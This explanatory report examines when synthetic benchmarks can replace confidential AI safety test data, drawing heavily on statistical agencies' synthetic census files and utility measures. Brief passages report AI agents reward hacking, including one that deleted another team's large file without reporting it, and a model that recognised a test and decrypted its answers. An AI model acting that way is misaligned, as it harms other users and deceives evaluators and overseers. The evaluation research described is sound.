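# When synthetic benchmarks can validly stand in for private AI safety evaluation data

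## Why are some AI safety tests confidential, and what could replace them?

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves in situations where it could do harm. AI companies, government institutes and independent testing firms run these evaluations before and after a model's release, and they keep many of the test items confidential. A public synthetic benchmark, meaning a set of artificial test items produced by a model or a procedure, could in principle replace a confidential one, so that anyone could run the test while the original stayed secret. Census bureaus and other statistical agencies have similarly released artificial records in place of people's real answers for decades. A reliable replacement must support the same conclusions as the confidential set without revealing what the secrecy protected.

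### What a safety evaluation consists of

A typical safety evaluation has four parts: a set of prompts or tasks, a rule for scoring the model's responses, a rate that summarises the scores, and a decision based on that rate. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reduces scoring to whether the model did "the right thing" on a specific input. Anthropic uses the results to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it and what the next round of safety training should cover.

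HarmBench, a simple public example, contains 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. A classifier (a second AI model that sorts text into categories) marks each reply safe or unsafe. If *k* of *n* replies are unsafe, the violation rate is *k*/*n*, so 12 unsafe replies out of 400 give a rate of 3%. How the requests are put to the model and how the replies are scored matter as much as the requests themselves. According to the *HarmBench* entry from AIMS, a Stanford University laboratory, Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard puts each request to the model directly and grades the replies with its own classifier. The original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and uses a different classifier. The same model can therefore have quite different violation rates on the same 400 requests.

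Other evaluations give the model a task. The testing firm Gray Swan publishes results from 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents engage in reward hacking, meaning they cheat to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

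Developers also test what a model can do, regardless of how it tends to behave. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes assessments of whether a model can automate sophisticated cyberattacks, conduct AI research on its own, or help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A violation rate doesn't measure the chance of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones. A test may also consist entirely of requests that real users seldom make, so Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar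 shares of self-harm requests (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%), but the adjusted estimates are about 1 and 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries, respectively. A public replacement that perfectly reproduces a confidential test's score will also reproduce any flaws in that score.

### Three reasons for secrecy

The most common worry is contamination, which happens when test items, or close variants of them, enter a model's training data, so that a good score may reflect memory. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a well-known sign of it: GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. For this reason, Gray Swan withholds the benchmark items for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the source of the reward-hacking results above, but publishes the rates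 and a definition of each. On the biological misuse test, for instance, it reports the chance that one attempt breaks through a model's safeguards, which is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Secrecy is only a partial cure. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which information about the answers can reach a model:

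- The item itself is in the training data, word for word or in paraphrase.
- The document from which someone wrote the item is in the training data.
- The training data postdate the event that the item asks the model to predict.
- The item is new, but its pattern is so familiar that the model can skip the reasoning.
- The model finds the answer during the test, in leftover files or on the web.

A private test set blocks only the first route on that list. In one of their examples, a confidential genomics test is contaminated from the start because it is built from published case reports. The last route is a growing problem as models gain tools. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to a public web-search test leaked through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model taking the test could find them. In some cases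 the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

Other tests are confidential because their content is dangerous. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests consist of attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, and the firm collects attacks for its tests through public competitions with cash prizes. A published item could give any reader a working attack. In some tests the answer key is the dangerous part, because it has to state correct answers about weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both usefulness to malicious actors and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing some safety information. The company has instead given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and will publish the results of its risk assessments.

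The remaining reason is user privacy. The most realistic test of a chatbot uses real user messages, and OpenAI has built one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A second model with fixed instructions then labelled the replies, and the share with a given fault was the forecast of its rate after release. OpenAI can use these forecasts when it decides whether to release the model, but it published only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons. According to Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, labs usually cannot share such conversations with outside researchers, so the most informative evidence often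 stays with the company that built the model.

The requirements for a replacement depend on why the test is confidential. If the concern is contamination, releasing new items of the same kind does no harm, at least until developers train on them. If the test contains private conversations, the subject matter may be harmless, but someone could recognise the person. Dangerous content is the hardest case because a more faithful copy is also more hazardous.

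### What secrecy costs

Outsiders who see only a score have to take it on trust. Truong and colleagues illustrate this with SEAL, a set of private leaderboards from Scale AI. Researchers cannot independently verify its results, study the errors on particular items or confirm that no model has seen the test before. Scale AI also sells training data to model developers, and that data may resemble the test. Keeping a test private does not guarantee that developers cannot see it, because an evaluator who tests a model over the internet has to send it every question, and the company that runs the model can log them.

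Errors in a confidential test are also harder to find. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers can find faulty items, accidental shortcuts and mismatches between a test's name and its content only by examining individual items and the responses to them. One of its examples is RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive output that could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT by 2023 but remained in wide use beyond 2024. The paper comes with an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, so that others can check for such faults. It calls for similar releases "whenever legally and ethically feasible", a condition that excludes much of what safety testers hold back.

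*LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes a trade-off between open benchmarks, which are transparent and reusable, and closed ones, which keep the test secret. Truong and colleagues think a benchmark can have many of the advantages of both, because its content and design are separable. The content is the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for matching responses to the keys, and the method of combining item scores into a total. The design is a statement of what the test should measure and the evidence that the scores measure it. They recommend keeping the content private and making the design public, following the example of the SAT, the American university admissions test. The SAT's owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

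*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, similarly withholds its live sentences and publishes its method, results and some illustrative examples. Outsiders can judge from a public design whether a test is sensible, but they need to see items to discover that a particular answer key is wrong or that half the items are near-duplicates. A stand-in, meaning a public test set that takes the place of a confidential one, gives them substitute items under the same design. Truong and colleagues would also keep scoring thresholds private, since developers can optimise for a rule they know. But a stand-in needs to use the confidential test's scoring rule, which makes that rule public. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a gap between the two scores comes from the items or from the rule, as the two versions of HarmBench show.

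### Four possible stand-ins

The simplest option is to publish a random sample of the confidential items. For a violation rate *v* and *n* independent items, the standard error is about √(*v*(1 − *v*)/*n*). If a model fails 5% of a large confidential set, its failure rate on 200 randomly chosen items will usually be between 2% and 8%. No other stand-in has this kind of statistical guarantee. But the sample consists of real items, so publishing it isn't an option for weapons questions or private conversations. If a test is secret only because of contamination, a published sample can work for a time. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, pairs public practice prompts with hidden ones.

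A second possibility is to generate synthetic items from the confidential ones, for example by having a language model rewrite each item or produce new ones in the same style. A close paraphrase keeps the difficulty of the original, but Angulo and colleagues class it as contamination, the same as a verbatim copy. An experiment they cite supports this view, since training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level. A looser rewrite reveals less of the original but may test something slightly different.

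People or AI models can also write test items from a specification alone, without seeing the confidential items. *M-GATE* states that its published procedures would let an independent team build a comparable set. Such a set can leak no more than the specification does. But it may not give the same scores, because a specification can fix the topics, format and scoring without fixing how hard the items are or how cleverly a harmful request is disguised.

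The last candidate is similar public data, which is real rather than synthetic and can be gathered without using the confidential set. Its weakness is that it was collected at a different time, from different people and for a different purpose. All four options make a set of test items public. The alternative is to leave the confidential items where they are and give outsiders supervised access, for instance through a secure enclave (a protected computing environment).

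### Four uses, in rising order of demand

Whether any of these stand-ins is valid depends on its use, and a dataset that works well for one purpose can mislead badly when used for another. For example, Sheahan and Carroll got useful estimates of ordinary conversational failures from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but their estimates of failures in tasks where the model uses tools were far worse.

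Synthetic test items have to meet the fewest requirements when a researcher is only checking that an evaluation program runs. They need the right format, realistic length and the usual oddities, but the scores they produce can be meaningless.

A stand-in used to rank models must put them in the same order as the confidential set does. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive abilities, has a public and a private part. Across 47 model configurations, the ability estimates from the two parts correlated at about 0.97. This is strong evidence that the two parts give similar rankings overall, but weaker evidence that they order similar models the same way, since a correlation over a wide range of ability can stay high while two such models swap places. The result also may not carry over to safety evaluations, because *GIM* is not a safety test.

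A stand-in benchmark can rank models correctly and still give the wrong failure rates. Suppose three models fail 2%, 4% and 8% of the tests in a confidential set, but 1%, 2% and 4% of those in its stand-in. The ranking is the same and the correlation is exactly 1, but the stand-in's rates are all half what they should be. Evaluators could correct for this if they knew the error was always a factor of two, but somebody would have to run models on both sets to find that out.

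Release decisions are the most demanding use, because the measured rate is compared with a threshold and a mistake has consequences. If the developer in the example refuses to release any model that fails more than 3% of the time, the model with a true rate of 4% scores 2% on the stand-in and is released. This is a false pass, in which a model meets the threshold on the stand-in but fails it on the confidential set. Good average agreement does not prevent such errors. Working from real conversations, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between the misbehaviour rates they forecast and the rates they later observed. But for one fault, in which the model superficially uses a search tool as if it were a calculator, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many.

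The order of these uses is not strict, since telling two nearly equal models apart can take more precision than confirming that a model is far below a threshold. Release is the hardest case because the decision usually concerns a new model. The evidence that a stand-in agrees with the confidential set comes from reference models, which have already been scored on both, and a new model may fail in ways that none of them did.

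## What do statistical agencies let users conclude from synthetic data?

Statistical agencies faced a similar problem decades ago. An agency that replaces confidential records with synthetic ones can compare the two files on every analysis it thinks of, but it can't foresee every analysis outsiders will want to run. The US Census Bureau therefore lets researchers explore its synthetic survey data but urges them not to publish results until its staff have repeated the analysis on the real records.

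### How an agency makes synthetic records

Alam, Dostie and colleagues (2020) credit the idea to the statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little. Rubin had earlier developed multiple imputation, which fills each gap in a survey several times with plausible values from a statistical model. In 1993 he proposed full synthesis, which treats the data for everyone outside the survey as missing, fills in the whole population, and releases samples of the invented people. Little proposed partial synthesis the same year, which replaces only the sensitive values in real people's records. According to the American Statistical Association's *Business and Tax Data*, the first published case of partial synthesis was the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the Federal Reserve Board replaces sensitive dollar amounts with imputed ones.

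Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2016) describe the general procedure in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data*. Let *X* be the data the agency will release unchanged and *Y* the data it will replace. In full synthesis, *X* is empty. The agency assumes that *Y* follows a distribution *f*(*Y* | *X*, *θ*), where *θ* is a set of unknown parameters. It estimates *θ* from the confidential records and draws new values of *Y* from the fitted distribution.

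A single distribution for hundreds of survey questions is too complex to specify directly, so agencies build one variable by variable. Suppose a file contains age, education and earnings. The agency first draws synthetic ages. It then fits a model that predicts education from age in the real records, and uses it to draw an education level for each synthetic person. Finally, it draws earnings from a model that predicts them from age and education. Each draw is random, so two synthetic people of the same age and education get different earnings, with about the same spread as among real people.

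This process preserves a relationship only if some model in the chain includes it. If the earnings model leaves out region, synthetic earnings will differ between regions only because age and education do. The user can't tell from the finished file whether a missing relationship was left out of the models or was absent from the real data.

### Why agencies release several copies

When statistical software calculates a standard error from a synthetic file, it treats the records as real observations. The standard error therefore accounts for sampling error but not for the extra error from generating the records with an estimated model. To measure that extra error, agencies run the synthesis several times and release all the resulting files.

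The user repeats the analysis on each of the *m* copies and takes the average of the estimates. Two further numbers give its uncertainty: *v*, the average of the variances (squared standard errors) that the copies report, and *b*, the variance of the estimates from one copy to the next. The total variance *T* is then:

- for full synthesis, *T* = (1 + 1/*m*)*b* − *v*
- for partial synthesis, *T* = *v* + *b*/*m*

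In full synthesis, the estimates differ between copies because the original survey left some doubt about the population and because each copy is a fresh random sample. The variance *b* includes both effects and *v* only the sampling effect, so the formula subtracts *v* to leave the doubt about the population. The remaining *b*/*m* accounts for having only *m* copies. In partial synthesis, each copy keeps the size and structure of the original survey, so *v* already measures the original sampling error. Here *b* measures only the noise from replacing values, and averaging over the copies divides that noise by *m*.

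Suppose the estimates of average household income from five copies are 47, 49, 50, 51 and 53 thousand dollars. The combined estimate is 50 and *b* is 5. If the estimated variance of each copy's average is 2, the total variance for full synthesis is 1.2 × 5 − 2 = 4, which gives a standard error of $2,000. For partial synthesis it is 2 + 5/5 = 3, which gives a standard error of about $1,700. A user who treated one copy as real data would report √2, or about $1,400. Stacking all five copies into one file would be worse, because the software would count five times as many people and report a standard error of about $600.

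These formulas correct for noise but not for a bad model. All the copies come from the same chain of models, so if the chain omits a relationship, every copy omits it, and the estimates can be close to one another and still be wrong.

According to Snoke and colleagues, users don't need the formulas if they only want to predict what the confidential file would show before they run the analysis on it. The average estimate and the plain average variance *v* are then enough, even from a single synthetic copy, provided that the synthesis models are right. A synthetic benchmark that stands in for a confidential safety test also aims to predict the result on that test.

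### The SIPP Synthetic Beta

The best-studied example comes from the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), a survey of American households' income and benefits. The Census Bureau linked respondents' answers to their tax and Social Security records in a file called the Gold Standard File. That file was too revealing to publish, so the Bureau released a synthetic version, the SIPP Synthetic Beta. The current version dates from 2018 and draws on nine survey rounds that began between 1984 and 2008. The Bureau models every variable, including the pattern of missing answers, and supplies four copies of the synthetic data, according to its *Synthetic SIPP Data*.

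Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, calculated more than 500 statistics on both the synthetic and the confidential file. Both work at the Census Bureau and had helped to run the service. The analyses all involved earnings and included replications of published economic studies. For descriptive statistics such as means and medians, the typical (median) difference between the two files was 8% of the confidential value. For regressions, which estimate how one variable depends on others, it was 24%. Some individual results were much closer than that, and others were lost entirely:

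| Analysis | Confidential file | Synthetic file |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings with an advanced degree, compared with not finishing high school | 328% | 453% |
| Return to schooling, simple regression | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Return to schooling, from changes within each person's earnings | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Effect of eligibility for the Vietnam draft on later earnings | −11.43% | −11.65% |
| Effect of a higher minimum wage on teenagers' wages | Wages rise | No significant effect |

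The way the Bureau built the file explains most of the failures. It modelled each year's earnings rather than the change from year to year, so analyses that follow the same person over time did badly. The researchers added the minimum wage figures afterwards from an outside source, and the synthetic workers' wages had no connection with them. Medians were almost identical in the two files, but means were less accurate because synthesis disturbs extreme values.

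The headline error also depends heavily on which analyses it includes. Stanley and Totty's later chapter, *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, reports that the typical regression error falls from 24% to 12% when one study, on disability insurance, is left out. An agency that had tested a slightly different set of analyses could have published half the error rate for the same data.

Economists often care more about an effect's direction and statistical significance than its exact size. Of 94 regression coefficients, 79% had the same sign in the synthetic and confidential data, and 59 (63%) led to the same statistical conclusion. Among the other 35, 31 were significant in the confidential data but not in the synthetic data. The synthetic data produced a spurious relationship in two cases and a significant effect in the wrong direction in two more. Stanley and Totty find the rarity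 of false discoveries reassuring. This pattern would be less reassuring in a safety test, where missing a real effect could produce a false pass.

The results were similar for the confidence intervals, which the two researchers calculated with a formula that allows for synthesis. The synthetic intervals were about twice as wide as those from the confidential data, yet they contained the confidential estimate only 35% of the time. With correct synthesis models, intervals that wide would nearly always contain it. The problem was therefore mostly bias, which extra synthetic copies of the data would not remove.

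Stanley and Totty expect future synthetic data to perform at least as well as this file, because the Bureau first built it in 2003 and newer methods are more accurate. They also note that they counted every difference as an error in the synthetic file, although survey answers and tax records contain mistakes too.

### The Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database

Business records are even harder to disguise than personal ones, because a large employer may be the only one of its kind. According to *Towards Unrestricted Public Use Business Microdata*, the Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database was the first publicly released file of individual business records in the United States. It appeared in 2011 and contains 21 million records of establishments (single business locations) from 1976 to 2000. The Census Bureau left out all geographic information, so users can't calculate state or county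 figures.

The accuracy of the synthetic data varied widely between users. Vilhuber (2024), in *Using containers for analysis validation at scale*, compared the synthetic and confidential results for six requests from five researchers. He measured confidence interval overlap, which is 1 when the two intervals coincide and 0 when they have nothing in common. For the business database, average overlap was 0.87 for one researcher and 0.22 for another. A third researcher made two requests, with averages of 0.16 and 0.10, and in the second of these at least three-quarters of the estimates had practically no overlap. The two requests that used the SIPP file averaged 0.49 and 0.39. An agency could therefore truthfully describe the business database as excellent or nearly useless, depending on which researcher's analysis it reported.

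The Census Bureau's *Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database* still labels the product experimental, and the Bureau told users it offered to check their results partly to learn where the data needed improvement.

### How users got results from the confidential files

Both products came with a validation service. Vilhuber, an economist who helped set it up at Cornell University around 2007, describes how it worked. Researchers logged in to a remote desktop, where they wrote and tested their programs on the synthetic data. Census staff then moved the finished code to a secure computer and ran it on the confidential file. If the code ran successfully, they checked that the output would not expose anybody and sent back the approved results.

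In the early years, this took a few weeks, compared with many months to get into one of the government's secure research data centres. It became much slower after the Bureau introduced new disclosure rules. Programs that ran well on the synthetic data also often broke on the confidential data, sometimes because the author had typed in an intermediate result by hand instead of letting the program calculate it. Staff had to debug these programs one at a time, which caused further delays.

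The Cornell server had about 300 registered users when it closed in 2022. The Bureau relaunched the SIPP service in another form in July 2024. Approved researchers now download the four synthetic files to their own computers and send their programs to the Bureau, which runs them for free. A simple, clean request can take as little as seven business days. The Bureau has announced no comparable relaunch of the business database on its product page, which describes research on a new version with differential privacy, a technique that sets a mathematical limit on how much the output can depend on any one record.

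A verification server reveals less than a validation service. It reports how similar the synthetic and confidential results are without releasing the confidential result. A researcher might learn that the intervals from the two datasets overlap by 90% and decide that the synthetic estimate is good enough. Stanley and Totty note that verification still takes staff time and leaks some private information, since each answer reveals something about the confidential data.

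Other countries have tried to automate the process by restricting what users can do. Statistics Canada limits the commands that remote users can include in their programs, and Norway's microdata.no has its own simplified statistical language. Vilhuber would rather let researchers use any method they like inside a container, a software package that bundles an analysis with everything it needs to run. The agency could test the container on synthetic data and then run it unchanged on the confidential file. He thinks this could cut the wait to hours if agencies also found a way to automate the privacy check on the output, which is now the main bottleneck.

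He concludes from this that the synthetic data can be less accurate when checking is fast. They need to be complex enough for researchers to develop their programs, but they don't have to give the right answers. How accurate a stand-in must be therefore depends on whether its users can later get a result from the confidential data.

### The dispute over the American Community Survey

The SIPP and business files gave researchers access to data they could not otherwise have had. The Census Bureau's plan for the American Community Survey (ACS), its main source of detailed information on the population, was more contentious because it would have replaced real records that researchers already used. These records are the Public Use Microdata Sample, a published sample of individual ACS responses. The Bureau already removes detail from them, swaps some values between households and partly synthesises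 the records of people in group accommodation. In spring 2021, a Bureau official told a conference of data users about plans to replace the sample with fully synthetic data by 2024.

The Bureau's main reason was that faster computers and large commercial databases make it easier to work out who is behind an anonymous record. It also suggested, in *Disclosure Avoidance Protections for the American Community Survey* (2022), that a synthetic file with a validation service could give researchers finer geographic detail than the current sample, and would let them account for the privacy protection when they calculate uncertainty.

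Researchers objected strongly. A series of posts on an ACS users' forum, *A Threat to the ACS from the Bureau Itself*, pointed out that synthetic data preserve only the relationships that someone deliberately modelled, so they are poorly suited to discovering anything unexpected. Steven Ruggles, the demographer who founded IPUMS, a widely used archive of census data at the University of Minnesota, compared the ACS files to a Hubble telescope for social science. *The shortcomings of synthetic census microdata* (2025) also disputes the need for the change. It argues that the only study of disclosure risk in the ACS sample did not establish a credible threat, and that the Bureau should find and fix specific weaknesses instead.

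The SIPP data provide a good test of the objection about unexpected findings. In 2015, the economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues studied how much of a couple's income the wife earns. In the confidential file, the number of couples drops abruptly at the point where the wife starts to earn more than her husband. The synthetic file showed no drop, and the researchers found it only because they had the Census Bureau rerun their analysis on the confidential data. Stanley and Totty rightly cite this as a success for validation, but it also supports the critics. Someone with no reason to suspect a drop would have seen a smooth curve in the synthetic data and might never have asked for a rerun.

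A week after the conference, following an uproar on Twitter, the Bureau backed away from its timetable and said there was no firm schedule, according to IPUMS's *Census Bureau Data*. In December 2022, it also put on hold a separate plan to apply differential privacy to the ACS by 2025, The Hill's *Census Bureau tables controversial privacy tool for survey* reported. The Bureau kept the existing sample, with its traditional protections, while research on the synthetic version continued.

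That research has since produced a prototype, which Freiman, Totty and Dajani describe in *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*. It uses decision trees to predict each variable from those already synthesised, and generates some characteristics of household members together so that, for instance, spouses have plausible ages. The researchers are testing it on about 1,700 regression-type statistics. The current public sample lacks the detail to produce almost 300 of these. On the rest, the synthetic data led to the same statistical conclusion as the Bureau's internal data 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the current sample.

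This comparison is fairer than comparing synthetic data with a perfect file, since the public already uses altered records. The prototype's agreement rate was also far higher than the 63% in the SIPP study, although the surveys and statistics were different. Still, the prototype gave a different conclusion in 10% of cases, compared with 6% for the current public sample, so switching to it would raise a researcher's error rate by about two-thirds. Freiman and colleagues consider the synthetic file comparable to the public sample for developing an analysis and say the Bureau would encourage users to validate their final results.

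Politics may now matter as much as accuracy. *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) reports that a recent ban on "noise infusion" rules out some of the Bureau's established privacy methods. The ban might not cover records drawn from a model, but it could affect the proposed validation service, which would run users' programs on a lightly perturbed copy of the internal data.

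### Explore on synthetic data, publish from the real data

Official guidance elsewhere recommends most synthetic data only for preparatory work. According to *Developing synthetic microdata through machine learning for firm-level business surveys* (2025), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which issues guidance to national statistical offices, recommends public synthetic files for two purposes. Researchers can debug code before sending a slow request to run it on internal data, and they can try out analyses before deciding which to submit to a validation server.

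The UK's Office for National Statistics set out a more detailed scale in a 2019 pilot study. The lowest grade copies only the format of the original file and is suitable for basic code testing. Higher grades preserve some of the relationships between variables and are useful for teaching and for trying out new methods. Only the top grade, a "replica", can replace the real data. It is also the grade an agency is least willing to publish, and the Office expected it to carry so much disclosure risk that it would probably have to stay in a secure facility. A public benchmark for checking that an evaluation program runs would sit at the bottom of this scale. One used to decide whether a developer may release a model would need to be a replica.

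Researchers rarely rely on synthetic results even when they could. Snoke and colleagues report that users of the American files and of the Scottish Longitudinal Study, which prepares synthetic extracts for individual researchers, almost always publish results from a final "gold-standard" analysis of the original data. Vilhuber found that almost none of the published articles at Cornell used the synthetic estimates. Some researchers had used the synthetic file mainly to get started while they waited for access to the confidential one.

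This division of labour has a scientific advantage because researchers have to choose a method before they know what the real data will show, which Stanley and Totty compare to a pre-analysis plan. Limits on the number of reruns also make it hard to keep trying until something significant turns up.

It also tempts the agency, which may know roughly what analysis a user has in mind, to tune the synthetic data to reproduce the result. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2021) advise against this in *Assessing, Visualizing and Improving the Utility of Synthetic Data*. Suppose a researcher expects earnings to rise in a straight line with age, and the agency generates earnings from a straight-line model. The synthetic and confidential data will give similar results, but the usual checks on the synthetic data will not show that real earnings level off and then fall. The researcher will then fit a straight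 line to the confidential data, and the gold-standard analysis will estimate its slope accurately even though a straight line is the wrong model.

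## Can one overall similarity score show that a synthetic set is good enough?

An overall similarity score can expose a bad synthetic set, but it can't show that a set is good enough for a particular use. Agencies calculate such scores because they have to judge a synthetic file before they know how it will be used. The most common score measures how well a classifier can tell the synthetic records from the confidential ones. The same method works on prompts in an AI safety test, but there it mainly detects differences in subject and style. A model's violation rate also depends on how hard each prompt is to handle safely.

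### Why agencies want a general check

*Utility Measures for Synthetic Data* notes that a user's results on the synthetic and original files can't be compared until the final analysis is complete, which is too late for the staff who create the synthetic file. Success on one analysis is also weak evidence about the next. The SIPP file, for example, produced very different results for the Vietnam draft and the minimum wage.

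A general check compares the synthetic and confidential datasets as a whole. If every combination of values is equally common in both, any analysis should give about the same result on either. But no real synthetic dataset meets this condition exactly, and a small overall difference can have a large effect on a particular analysis.

### How the classifier method works

Statisticians proposed the propensity score mean-squared error (pMSE) in 2009 for data altered to protect privacy, and Snoke and colleagues adapted it to synthetic data. The calculation has four steps:

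1. Stack the confidential and synthetic records into one file of *N* rows, and label each row as real or synthetic.
2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the other columns.
3. For each row, record the classifier's estimate *p* of the probability that the row is synthetic. This is the row's propensity score.
4. Take the average of (*p* − *c*)² over all the rows, where *c* is the share of rows that are synthetic, usually one half.

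If the classifier can't tell the files apart, it gives every row a *p* equal to *c*, and the pMSE is 0. If it separates two files of equal size perfectly, every *p* is 0 or 1 and the pMSE is 0.25.

A good synthetic file should not score 0. Two random samples from the same population always differ slightly, and the classifier will pick up some of these accidental differences. An exact copy of the confidential file does score 0, but it protects nobody. Snoke and colleagues therefore worked out the average score under a correct synthesis, in which the model that produced the synthetic data is the one that generated the confidential data. For a logistic regression, a standard classifier that adds up weighted columns, it is:

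expected pMSE = (*k* − 1)(1 − *c*)²*c*/*N*

Here *k* is the number of coefficients in the classifier, including the constant. Each extra coefficient gives the classifier another way to fit accidental differences, and more rows make those differences smaller. Dividing the observed pMSE by this expected value gives the pMSE ratio, which averages 1 for a correct synthesis and is higher for a worse one.

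In their main example, the data have ten variables. The classifier has one coefficient for each variable, 45 for the pairs of variables and a constant, so *k* is 56. With 5,000 records in each file, *N* is 10,000 and *c* is 0.5. The expected pMSE is 55 × 0.5² × 0.5/10,000, or 0.000688.

Snoke and colleagues checked the formula on simulated data, varying the correlations between variables from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They synthesised each dataset once with a model that preserved the correlations and once with a model that ignored them, and repeated this 1,000 times. When the synthesis preserved the correlations, the average ratio stayed between 0.99 and 1.02. When it ignored them, the average ratio was about 21 for correlations of 0.1, 105 for correlations of 0.5 and 158 for correlations of 0.9.

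Real data never come exactly from a model, so practitioners accept ratios above 1. Raab and colleagues aim for less than 10. *Utility and Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private Synthetic Categorical Data* (2022) reports from experience that files with ratios below 10 agree well with the original data and those below 30 are generally usable.

These thresholds don't transfer to small datasets. The expected pMSE falls as the files grow, but a flaw's effect on pMSE does not, so the same flaw produces a higher ratio in a larger file. A synthetic file that ignored correlations of 0.1 had a ratio of 21 with 5,000 records in each file. With 500 records, which is still more than the 400 items in a safety benchmark like HarmBench, the same flaw would give a ratio between 3 and 4, which easily passes.

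### The score depends on the classifier

Suppose a synthesis shuffles marital status at random among everyone in a census. The file still has the right numbers of children and widows, so a classifier must use age and marital status together to detect errors such as six-year-old widows. In data from the Scottish Health Survey, a classifier that used each variable separately gave a ratio of just 1.3 for a synthesis that had scrambled every relationship this way.

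A classification tree, which sorts records by a series of yes-or-no questions, can find more complicated differences. Snoke and colleagues compared it with logistic regression on 1901 census records for 40,857 households in Edinburgh. They synthesised the records in three ways and ran three regressions on each version to explain the household head's work status, whether the head had a disability, and the number of rooms in the home. The table gives the pMSE ratio from each classifier and the typical confidence interval overlap. This version of the overlap measure is negative when there is a gap between the intervals.

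| Synthesis method | Ratio, logistic classifier | Ratio, tree classifier | Overlap, work status | Overlap, disability | Overlap, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification trees | 7.9 | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Regression on ranked values | 67.3 | 11.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | −0.53 |
| Ordinary regression | 11.4 | 33.9 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

Ordinary regression produced a file in which some households had a negative number of lodgers or rooms. That file still scored far better than the one made from ranked values under the logistic classifier, but three times worse under the tree classifier.

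The file made with trees scored best with both classifiers, and its ratios were below 10, but it was the least accurate of the three for work status and disability. The other two methods did well on those regressions because they had used almost the same models to create the data. On the number of rooms, where they had no such advantage, the tree file was the most accurate. A good general score therefore did not guarantee accurate results. Accurate results on two regressions did not guarantee a sensible file either, and Snoke and colleagues would reject the file with negative values whatever its scores.

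A classifier can be too flexible or too simple to give a useful score. If a tree grows without limit, it memorises individual records and gives values of *p* near 0 or 1 even under a correct synthesis, which leaves the score little room to rise when the synthesis is wrong. If the tree makes no splits, every *p* is 0.5 and any synthetic file gets a perfect score. Trees also have no fixed number of coefficients, so the formula for the expected pMSE doesn't apply. The analyst can instead shuffle the real and synthetic labels many times, recalculate the score each time and use the average.

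The statistician Jörg Drechsler found in 2022 that the pMSE tends to favour synthetic data made with the same type of model as the classifier, and that it can miss clear improvements in the data. *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023), a review of synthetic data methods, recommends adding simple "fit-for-purpose" checks, such as whether the population totals are right and every age is positive.

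Raab and colleagues found that the choice of classifier matters more than the formula that turns its predictions into a score. They also recommend comparing variables one at a time, and then in pairs, to locate a fault. In one synthetic survey, body weight had a ratio of 53 while no other variable exceeded 3. The synthesis had created too many missing values for weight, which they say is easy to fix by generating weight earlier in the sequence. Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, get similar information from the classifier itself, using methods for explaining machine learning models to find which values or combinations of values reveal that a record is synthetic.

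### How well general checks rank synthetic data

An agency often has several candidate synthetic datasets and wants to know which is best. El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2022), in *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods*, tested whether six general checks could identify the best one. They took 30 health datasets, with between 87 and 44,842 patients each, and generated 20 synthetic versions of every dataset with each of three methods. They used logistic regression to predict a patient outcome from the real and the synthetic data, and ranked a method best if its predictions came closest in accuracy to those from the real data.

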